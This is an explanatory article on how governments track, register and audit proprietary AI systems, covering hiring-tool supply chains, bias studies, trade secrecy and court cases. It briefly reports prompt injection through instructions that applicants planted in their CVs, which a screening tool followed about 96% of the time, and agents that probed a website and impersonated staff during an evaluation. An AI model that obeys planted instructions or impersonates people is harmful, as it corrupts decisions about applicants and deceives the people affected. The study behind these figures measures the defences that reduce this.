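# Tracking and Auditing Proprietary AI Systems: Registration, Disclosure and Outside Access

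## Closed AI systems and what governments want to know about them

A proprietary AI system is one whose owner keeps its code, trained parameters or records from the public. Many everyday AI systems are proprietary, from chatbots to the software that sorts job applications. Customers can see the output they get from such a system, but they learn little about how the owner built it, what the owner's tests found, or how it treats other people. Governments usually start out knowing just as little, and officials cannot enforce a rule against a system they have never heard of or cannot examine.

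Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, describe good governance of AI as partly an information problem. They think reliable information is close to necessary, as it is for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, though far from sufficient. They give two reasons not to rely on developers for it. Developers may be dishonest, as tobacco companies were when they concealed data on the harm their products caused for about fifty years. A developer may also have missed a fault, because nobody can try out every use of a general-purpose model.

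### From training to a rejected application

Suppose a hospital advertises for a billing clerk, receives 900 applications and uses a screening tool to decide which ones a recruiter reads. The hospital bought the tool from a recruitment-software company, which built it on a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) rented from a large AI developer. If an application is rejected, each of these three organisations holds a different part of the explanation.

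The developer's engineers write source code, the human-readable instructions of a program. Part of that code sets up billions of numbers and a procedure for adjusting them. During training, the procedure processes huge quantities of text and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next word. Further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer the developer wants. The finished numbers, called weights, define the AI model because they determine how it turns an input, such as a CV and a question, into an answer.

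At first, only the developer knows which texts the system was trained on, how much computing power the training took and which problems testing found. It may publish some of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

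The developer may also use the model within the company, before customers know about it or without ever selling it. This is called internal deployment, and it is hard for a government to notice because there is no product on sale and no buyer to ask. It still matters because a model can do harm without reaching an outside user, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

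The recruitment-software company comes in next. If it rents the model, it normally never receives the weights. Its program sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines, even if the training data and code stay private. (NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses the phrase "open foundation model" for powerful models with widely available weights.)

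Either way, the company then adapts the model to the job. OpenAI has described how this worked at the job site Indeed, which wanted short explanations of why a vacancy suited a particular person. In 2023, Indeed's engineers began by putting a few worked examples into the prompts, the instructions sent to the model with each request. The explanations improved, but the prompts used a lot of text at Indeed's scale. The two companies therefore fine-tuned a smaller GPT model, training it further on examples of the output they wanted. It performed about as well on 60% less text, and the service grew from 1 million to 20 million messages a day. Indeed's feature invites people to apply and does not turn anyone away, but a company could build a screening tool the same way. One supplier's models can also end up in many different features. In an interview with OpenAI, Indeed counted more than a hundred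 AI features of its own, over a dozen of which it works on with OpenAI.

The hospital is therefore buying an AI system, which is a model together with the software, instructions, filters and tools through which people use it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes the parts of one such system, a CV screener. Besides the model, the screener has prompts, a list of job requirements, rules for how an assessment affects an applicant's progress, and permissions that settle who may waive a requirement. It gives its verdict in a fixed form, which might be a yes or no, a score or a ranking, and keeps a record of each assessment. The paper treats fitness for use as a property of this whole configuration, not of the model alone.

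Under European law, the software company is the system's "provider" because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the hospital is the "deployer" because it uses the system in its own work. American rules tend to call the provider a "developer" or "vendor", as Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) note in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*. The AI developer at the top of the chain is also a provider, because it supplies the model, and this makes it harder to determine who owes information to whom.

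After the sale, knowledge splits further. The software company knows its prompts and fine-tuning but, according to Sharma and Molamohammadi, sees little of how the tool performs at each customer, and it may lack reliable data on applicants' race or age. The hospital has the applications, sets the cut-off score and knows whom it hired. It often gets only a high-level summary of the tool, although employment law holds it liable for discrimination. The applicant knows only the outcome and may not know that software played a part in it.

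Some of the missing information is not known to anyone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial reasons. It may not realise that it created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' components work together. Sharma and Molamohammadi illustrate the third reason with a program that extracts facts from CVs, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off, each unbiased when tested alone but discriminatory in combination. They argue that even with full cooperation no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too strong, because the employer and its supplier could run the assembled tool on past applications and learn whether its results were skewed, though not necessarily which component caused it. Sharma and Molamohammadi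 themselves recommend testing the integrated system.

### Why "the code" is only part of what is closed

If an older program rejects every applicant with less than two years' experience, a competent reader of its source code can find the line that does this. The hospital's tool may contain no such line. Its code passes the CV to the model, carries out a very long series of multiplications and collects the result. Which applicants do well depends mostly on the model's weights and the settings around them.

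Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) show in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that the choice of model can affect which applicants are offered an interview. They gave fourteen models the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name. The yes rate for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or a gap in the other direction, the largest being 3.01 points for a small model from Meta. The fourteen models differ in size and design as well as in their weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights alone. For a software company, though, switching between them can be as simple as changing the model's name in its program.

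The setting in which a model is used can matter just as much, even when its weights stay fixed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple CV tests from earlier research and told the models not to discriminate, and they hardly did. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

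Roy and colleagues found a similar dependence on settings when they tested who could get a screening tool to break its rules. Without explicit controls, their tool complied with about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override a decision. Permission rules and a clear separation between instructions and CV text could reduce that to 1%. For commands that applicants had written into their CVs, compliance fell from about 96% to under 6%, though the benefit varied between models.

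Roy and colleagues also looked for name-based bias and found little or none in the four models they tested. This need not contradict the other two studies, because each team tested different models under different settings, and whether a model is biased depends on the settings.

A regulator who obtained only the source code of the hospital's tool would learn how the tool processes a CV but very little about which applicants it favours. To find that out, the regulator would have to run the exact model with the software company's prompts and filters and the hospital's cut-off. A tool built on an open-weight model can be as closed as any other, because the software company can fine-tune the public model and add its own prompts without disclosing either.

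### Four separate questions

Several groups want information about this chain. Regulators need it to enforce rules. The hospital, as a buyer, needs it to choose between products and may be held responsible for the results. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers, who need reliable ways to check that the safeguards a company has promised exist. Applicants need to know enough to complain. The plaintiffs in a California lawsuit claim that Eightfold AI compiled and ranked profiles of job applicants without their knowledge, according to the trade publication HR Dive (2026). Applicants who don't know they have been profiled have no reason to ask for an explanation.

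Governments also want to know about AI development and use more broadly. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that they could track the computing power and data that go into AI systems, who develops them and where, how developers test them, how many people use them and how many accidents follow. It warns that governments may get a skewed picture if they rely on what companies choose to supply.

It helps to split all this into four questions:

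1. What exists? That is, which systems are in use, who made them and who runs them.
2. What does the maker say about its system?
3. What can an outsider inspect?
4. Can others trust the inspection, and is its result still true?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next, though people often assume it does. *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California, is an example. Workday sells recruitment software and says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. The first named plaintiff says that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies discriminating, and the court has not decided whether it did.

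Even finding out where the tools were in use took court orders. In July 2025, HR Dive reported, Judge Rita Lin told Workday to list the customers that had enabled HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company Workday had bought. The plaintiffs then proposed letting applicants pick out their employers from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would harm its customers and its own competitive position. In August, according to HR Dive, the judge let Workday give a list of employers that had enabled AI features only to an outside administrator. Such a list also does not show what happened to any one person. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, and Workday argued in November 2026 that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Bot Mutiny, in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), stresses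 that this is the company's argument, not a finding. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Workday told HR Dive that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics" such as race or age. That may be accurate, but it doesn't establish how the tools treat older applicants. Karvonen and Marks found that language models could become biased on anonymised CVs from the name of a college alone, though Workday's features may work quite differently. Workday also says in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, but that statement doesn't include the results.

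On 29 May 2026, a California federal court denied the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them, whether or not they were also trade secrets. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a fact sheet. The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers, but the court held that Workday did not control those records. Under Workday's contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some third parties, however, had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. An agency with inspection powers might do better than a private litigant, but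 the evidence would be spread across just as many organisations.

Access would not have settled everything either. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages. An examiner of the hospital's tool could also go wrong by running only the simple tests on which Karvonen and Marks's models looked fair. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry a grade showing how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

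An accurate audit can also become outdated. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024 and to no measurable gap in 2026. If the hospital's supplier had moved from one model to the next, an earlier report on the tool would have got even the direction of the bias wrong. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and employers may not log their settings. The hospital could then be unable to check which version of the tool, at which cut-off, rejected the billing clerk.

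## Why independently built AI systems are hard to count and locate

The hospital's screening tool and the companies behind it are much harder for officials to find than a nuclear power station. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016) explained why this is generally so. The dangers that occupied regulators in the twentieth century, such as reactors, toxic chemicals and mass-produced goods, came from expensive facilities. Only governments and large companies could afford to build these, and the people who ran them had to be there in person. Regulators could therefore easily learn who was involved and where. Scherer argued that AI development need not leave such traces, because of four features of how people do the work.

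### Scherer's argument

*Discreetness* means that AI development needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can contribute code to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. Scherer thought this was the most jarring difference from older sources of danger.

The law professor John McGinnis had already made the same point in *Accelerating AI* (2010). Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had proposed that humanity give up research that might lead to machines beyond its control, and McGinnis replied that nobody could verify a worldwide halt. Few groups other than states have the resources to build a nuclear bomb, but AI research could go on in a garage or in institutions no richer than colleges, and there were many possible routes to a powerful system. He doubted that a country could enforce a ban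 even on its own residents, so he wanted governments to fund research into safe AI through grants instead of regulating the field heavily. Scherer thought that even the comparison with colleges overstated the resources needed.

*Diffuseness* means that the people working on a single component may be far apart and share no employer. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone can propose changes to. On 2 April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to it. Some listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India on their profiles, and others listed none. A government that regulated its own citizens' work on such a project might hardly affect the result.

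*Discreteness* means that different people can make the parts of a system at different times without coordinating. The developer of a free library often doesn't know who will build on it. Scherer expected many AI systems to be a mix of free and purchased components from many companies.

*Opacity* means that owners can keep a system's inner workings secret, and that outsiders may not be able to deduce them from the finished product. Scherer contrasts such systems with cars. A car has about 30,000 parts, often from many suppliers, but its designers, parts makers and ordinary mechanics all understand how the parts interact. The buyer of a proprietary software component, however, may never see its code, so downstream manufacturers and distributors, as well as consumers, could miss a fault in an AI system.

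The four features make it hard to regulate AI before it does harm, because an official may not know whom to inspect. They also make it hard to compensate people afterwards, because a victim could face dozens of contributors, some of whom finished their part years before anyone thought of the system that did the damage. Scherer thought a company could move its development work abroad if one country's rules became too intrusive.

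Scherer still saw ways to regulate AI. Courts have long divided liability when several companies' components contribute to a car accident, and they could do the same for AI. Legislatures could reduce opacity by requiring companies to publish the code and specifications of systems they sell, or by limiting the liability of companies that are more open. Scattered and invisible work seemed harder to regulate, but Scherer predicted that if computing power turned out to be crucial, national governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. Regulators would then have familiar, highly visible organisations to oversee. His evidence was that Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and that governments, large research institutions and large companies ran most of the world's leading supercomputers.

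### How far large data centres solve the problem

The prediction has come true for the largest models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which no college could match.

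Buildings on this scale are also easy to see. An Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, a research institute, follows such sites through satellite images and permit records, and a government could do the same. A company also cannot easily move such a site abroad, so Scherer's worry about relocation is much weaker for frontier training. McGinnis's contrast with nuclear weapons, which he limited to the technology of his day, is much weaker there too.

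This is a serious objection to the claim that AI is hard to locate, but it applies only to the places where the largest models come from. A satellite image can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not which models are running inside or who is using them. Cloud companies rent out their chips, so the owner is often not the user. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still gives less than half, so a regulator who watched only these five developers would miss most of the world's AI computing.

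Internal deployment leaves no outward sign either, since the building looks the same when staff begin using a new model.

Much of the work that follows training doesn't need a large data centre. A hospital's software supplier can adapt a rented model from an ordinary office. Building an agent, which is a model that software runs repeatedly and equips with tools to carry out a task, may need little more than an account with a model provider. Agents that aren't anybody's product can also affect outsiders. Epoch AI reports that in October 2026, agents probed its website and impersonated its staff during an outside evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. A list of AI products on the market would not normally include a test set-up like this.

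Using an open-weight model requires even less contact with a large company, because a person who has downloaded the weights can run and alter them without telling anyone. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a widely used website for sharing models, reports that the median open model people download has 406 million weights, small enough for an ordinary laptop. The strongest open-weight models are far bigger and need expensive hardware, but not the hardware that a frontier developer needs for training. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that these models trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If that gap persists, an ability that only a few visible companies can produce today will be available to download in about half a year.

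So training a frontier model is no longer discreet, but most of what happens to a model later is. Frontier development is also less diffuse than Scherer imagined, because each developer has a head office and employment contracts, but the work around open models is about as scattered as he expected. Hugging Face found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups concentrated on compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models.

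Opacity also remains a problem, though a model can be secret in some respects and public in others. A commentary on Scherer's article, published by the technology think tank IEET, ranks diffuseness and opacity as probably the most serious of the four problems. Discreteness looks at least as troublesome for anyone trying to count AI systems. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sets the cut-off score, it isn't obvious how many systems there are.

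### Attempts at a count

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, made an early attempt to list everybody working on artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. In 2017 its director, Seth Baum, found 45 active projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

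Nearly all of this increase came from better searching. For the second survey, the team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first. They then corrected the 2017 figure to 70 active projects, over a third of which the first survey had missed. Between the two dates, 13 projects stopped and 15 started, a net increase of two.

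Fitzgerald and colleagues treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound because they used only public information and searched mainly in English, so they would have missed any project that kept quiet. They also found many projects that announced they were working on general AI but showed no other sign of doing so. Listing these separately was sensible, but it requires someone to judge what counts as real activity.

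A count of projects also hides differences in their size. The largest project in the 2020 survey had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne. The survey did not cover narrow tools, so it would have missed the hospital's CV screener, although narrow tools were the systems most people were likely to encounter.

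Epoch AI counts models instead of projects, and its main database held more than 3,500 in July 2026. An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add others by hand. The count depends heavily on how the models are defined. *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, a student exercise, found about 3,237 models in an earlier copy of the database. About 981 were "notable", for example because other researchers cited them often or many people used them. About 491 were "large-scale", and only about 137 were "frontier" models, meaning they were among the ten with the most training computation when they came out.

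Several laws also sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic on two numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 met Epoch's standard for notable models. An earlier Epoch AI dataset had 11 models above 10²³ FLOP for 2020 and 81 by 2024. Some of the increase may come from better searching, as it did for GCRI, but training runs of this size have certainly become more common.

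By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out. Developers often don't say how much computation they used, so the researchers estimate it from a model's test scores. When they tried this method on models with known figures, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, they could only suggest a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that keeps its training details secret can leave outsiders unsure which side of a legal threshold its model is on.

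In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. This projection excludes unannounced models. Epoch AI thinks the largest models at any given time are likely to be publicly known. That seems reasonable for models intended for release, but much less so for models that a developer keeps for its own use.

Public repositories give totals of a very different size. Hugging Face had 2,977,069 public models in mid-2026, by its own count. GitHub had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from 1 million in 2020, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A repository can hold anything from a finished product to a student's homework, so neither number is a count of AI systems in use.

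Download counts help to separate widely used models from the rest. Hugging Face found that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular, or 0.01% of them, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between 2020 and 2025, shows that researchers can track downloads week by week. They cannot track how a model is used after it is downloaded. One downloaded copy may serve a million people, and thousands of downloads may come from a program that fetches the same file each time it runs a test.

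### One model or 4,800 systems

These totals differ so much partly because each counts a different thing. A model is a file that people can copy, alter and build into other products, so a single training run can lead to any number of systems. This makes AI systems harder to count and locate than cars, which each have one number plate and can be in only one place at a time.

Suppose the large AI developer in the hospital's supply chain trains one base model and releases four versions of it: one for chat, one that reasons at length before it answers, and a later update of each. Fifty business customers each fine-tune a version for their own purposes. Together they sell 80 products, including the CV screener. An average of 60 organisations use each product, and each organisation, including the hospital, has its own settings. That makes 4,800 installations, all of which depend on one training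 run.

| What one counts | Number | What the count is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 1 | Deciding which developer should test for severe dangers before release |
| Released versions | 4 | Tracing a fault to a particular version and withdrawing it |
| Fine-tuned models | 50 | Finding out who may have weakened the developer's safeguards |
| Products | 80 | Enforcing consumer and discrimination law against sellers |
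| Installations | 4,800 | Finding the people affected and the organisation that made the decision |

Epoch AI would count one model here, because it counts training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model, for example, since the company made R1 by training V3 further. This method works well for studying how many companies can afford very large training runs, but it would work badly for an agency that enforces employment law, because bias in hiring depends on the settings as well as the model. The agency would need to know about products and often about installations. The list of employers that Judge Lin ordered Workday to provide was a list of installations.

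Counting everything at the finest level can leave an agency with a very large number of models to inspect. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 including every model whose uploader had tagged it with the name. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 derivatives, with between 180 and 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026. An agency that spent just one hour on each new model would need more than thirty full-time inspectors for this family alone, and many of them would be checking compressed copies of models they had already seen.

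Because downloads are so concentrated, an agency could save a lot of work by starting with the most popular models. This makes sense for faults that affect many people at once. It works less well for discrimination or deliberate misuse, because a large employer may be screening applicants with a model that has 150 downloads, and a criminal needs only one copy.

Counts at one level also don't always add up to the count at another. If the CV screener used one company's model to read applications and another's to write the rejection letters, it would appear under both developers, and an agency that added up their lists would count it twice. Conversely, an auditor who treats a company's best-known product as its only AI system can miss the others. A useful register would therefore need to record which product uses which version of which model, and who runs it.

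Counting AI systems also requires deciding what counts as AI, and Scherer found no definition that experts agreed on. In his example, cited in IEET's commentary, a simple stamping machine would count as AI if the term meant any machine that acts towards a goal. The commentary fairly notes that governments regulate "energy" and "medicine" without perfect definitions. But a vague definition is a bigger problem for a count than for a general rule. An inspector can decide borderline cases as they come up, but totals from countries that define AI differently can't be compared.

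### Giving developers a reason to come forward

Scherer's own proposal would reduce the need to search for developers. He sketched a law, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency would define AI, subject to the legislature's approval, and revise the definition from time to time. Certification would affect what happened in court, but the agency could not ban a system for lacking it.

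If a certified system harmed someone, the victim would have to prove that a company had been negligent in designing, making or operating it. Companies that sold or used an uncertified system commercially would be liable for the harm however careful they had been. The victim could also recover the full amount from any one company in the chain, which would then have to pursue the others for their share. This deals well with the problem of separately made parts, because the victim would need to find only one of the companies responsible.

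Developers would have a financial reason to make themselves known. To apply for a certificate, they would submit the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the test results and any other information relevant to safety. The agency would then run its own tests and could approve a system for only some uses.

However, the incentive depends on the risk of being sued, which is small when victims don't know that software played a part. Someone who puts an altered model online for free may have too little money to be worth suing. Scherer also wanted to exempt most programs that had been in commercial use for at least a year when the law passed, to avoid disrupting existing businesses. The agency could set up a separate review for dangerous exempt programs, but it would have to find them first.

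He expected many lawsuits to depend on whether a system was still the version that the agency had certified. A judge would look for the point at which someone had modified it, and only the companies responsible up to that point would keep their protection. To discourage changes, the agency could withdraw protection from a developer that supplied distributors without a licence forbidding them to modify the system. This approach would suit a product that leaves the factory finished, but it fits language models badly because customers are often paying for the freedom to adapt them. In the example, the model's certificate would not cover any of the fifty companies that fine-tuned it, so each would need its own.

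The agency would also need the weights, prompts and settings, which Scherer's list of required information does not name.

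## Trade secrecy and technical opacity as separate obstacles

If the hospital's suppliers gave an agency full access to the code, weights, prompts and cut-off score, an official could run the screening tool on the rejected clerk's CV and get the same verdict, but might still not know why the tool reached it.

Secrecy and technical opacity can therefore each keep outsiders from understanding an AI system. Secrecy means that somebody has the information and won't share it. Technical opacity is the difficulty of explaining a system's behaviour even with full access to its code and weights. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) traces the "black box" problem to both. A legislature or a judge can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but cannot obtain an explanation that nobody has. Lawmakers can at most respond to technical opacity by keeping unexplained systems out of certain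 decisions.

### Four cases

COMPAS, a tool that American courts and prison services use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime, is secret but fairly simple. Its developer, Northpointe, describes the violence score in its guide for practitioners as a weighted sum of measures of a person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and past failures to comply with supervision. The software multiplies each measure by a fixed weight and adds the results. Northpointe does not disclose the weights. A defence lawyer who had them, and the table that converts the total into a score from one to ten, could check the result with a calculator.

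A large open-weight model is the reverse. Anyone can download one of Alibaba's open Qwen models and look at every weight, but this doesn't reveal why the model prefers one CV to another. Researchers can still run paired tests like those of Gao and colleagues, and with the weights they can also study the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks found patterns in their models' calculations that tracked race and gender, and cancelling them out greatly reduced the bias in hiring decisions. This partly explains a tendency across thousands of CVs, but it doesn't explain why any one applicant was rejected.

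If the hospital's tool runs on a rented closed model, it is both secret and hard to explain, and it is easy to let one obstacle excuse the other. Even if nobody can fully explain the model, that doesn't justify withholding the cut-off score, the prompts or the results of the company's own bias tests, which people can understand.

Neither obstacle applies to the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Its designers have published its nine factors and the points for each. The score may still be inaccurate or unfair, but critics can argue about that directly. Technical opacity is also partly a choice. An organisation that replaces a published points system with a language model has chosen something it can't fully explain, even if it never meant to hide anything.

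Publishing the source code would more or less solve the problem with COMPAS, as long as the fixed numbers and the conversion table came with it. It would do little for the hospital's tool, because most of what matters is in the weights and settings. *On the path to the future*, a legal article on the EU's plans for AI regulation, argues that even source code and complete training data would not guarantee oversight of a system that keeps changing, unless there is a way to observe its earlier versions. The article also describes "strategic" opacity, in which a company complies with a transparency rule by releasing so much material that nobody can find the important part.

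### What counts as a trade secret

Companies usually defend this kind of secrecy by calling the information a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union quoted the EU's definition of the term in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Information qualifies if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

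A company can call almost anything a trade secret, since no office examines the claim in advance the way a patent office examines an invention. Often nobody tests the claim until there is a dispute. Some laws do require proof at that point. When a company wants to keep its information out of public records released in Texas, the state's Attorney General looks for "specific factual evidence" that the company protected the information and that secrecy gives it independent economic value. An agreement to keep the information confidential is not enough.

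The weights of a closed frontier model would easily meet these criteria, while those of an open Qwen model would not because they are public. Test results showing that a product is discriminatory are a harder case. They may well have commercial value because they are secret, but few people would want the law to protect that kind of value.

Trade-secret law mainly protects against people who obtain or use a secret improperly. It doesn't generally entitle a company to refuse a lawful demand, and the EU directive that defines trade secrets leaves in place laws that require disclosure to the public or the authorities. Difficulties arise when someone with a right to fair treatment needs the secret to check whether a decision was correct.

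### Secret scores in court

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

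Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had seen the report's list of 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him, so he could have corrected any mistakes in it. The sentencing judge had seen the same report, and had said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores.

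The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment must also carry warnings, including that the developer's claim of secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs its factors, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

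The argument about the questions and answers seems weak, because someone who checks the inputs to a score still doesn't know whether it was calculated correctly or whether its weights are sensible. The secrecy also left a dispute over gender unresolved. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, whereas the state said that it only compared men with other men. Anyone with the formula could presumably have settled this quickly. The court ruled without finding out, on the grounds that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

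Teachers in Houston did better a year later. From 2011 to 2015, their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its algorithms even to the district, which did not check the scores or hire anyone else to check them.

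In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that SAS had calculated their EVAAS scores correctly. He let them proceed with their claim that this violated procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair chance to answer before the government takes something away. He rejected their other claims, including one that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be rational. On that claim, he reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. The ruling came before any trial, and the parties settled later that year.

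The Houston scores would have been hard to check even without trade secrecy. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each teacher's score also depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one mistake meant re-running the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone's score. To check their own score, a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores as well as the program. Even a perfect calculation would have left open whether EVAAS measured good teaching, which Smith treated as a separate question.

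Smith didn't order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public agency makes such serious decisions with a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. This seems sensible because it puts the burden of secrecy on the vendor, which can keep its secret but may lose a customer that has to justify its decisions.

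The outcomes probably differed largely because of how much depended on the score. Houston had given low scores as a reason for ending teachers' contracts, whereas Loomis's judge said the scores had made no difference. A defendant in Loomis's position can hardly disprove such a statement.

In the European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and argued that a trade secret relieved it of any duty to tell her more. A court in Vienna also saw clear signs that the information it had given her was wrong, because the score she received suggested that her credit was very good.

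In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and covers fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. A company can't satisfy it by giving the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

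The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

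Telling people what would have changed the result may help with technical opacity. The hospital could rerun its tool on altered versions of the clerk's CV and report that another year of experience would have been enough, without anyone understanding the model's internal workings. But the answer might change with the wording of the CV, and the hospital would choose which alternatives to try.

Busuioc and colleagues had objected to this kind of transparency before the ruling. When the law requires explanations instead of records, the company decides what to reveal, and no outsider checks whether its account is true. CK's misleading score illustrates their concern. Under the Court's ruling, an authority or a judge can check the explanation, but usually only after someone has complained and persisted. An Austrian court had found in CK's favour in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that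 decision more than five years later.

### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

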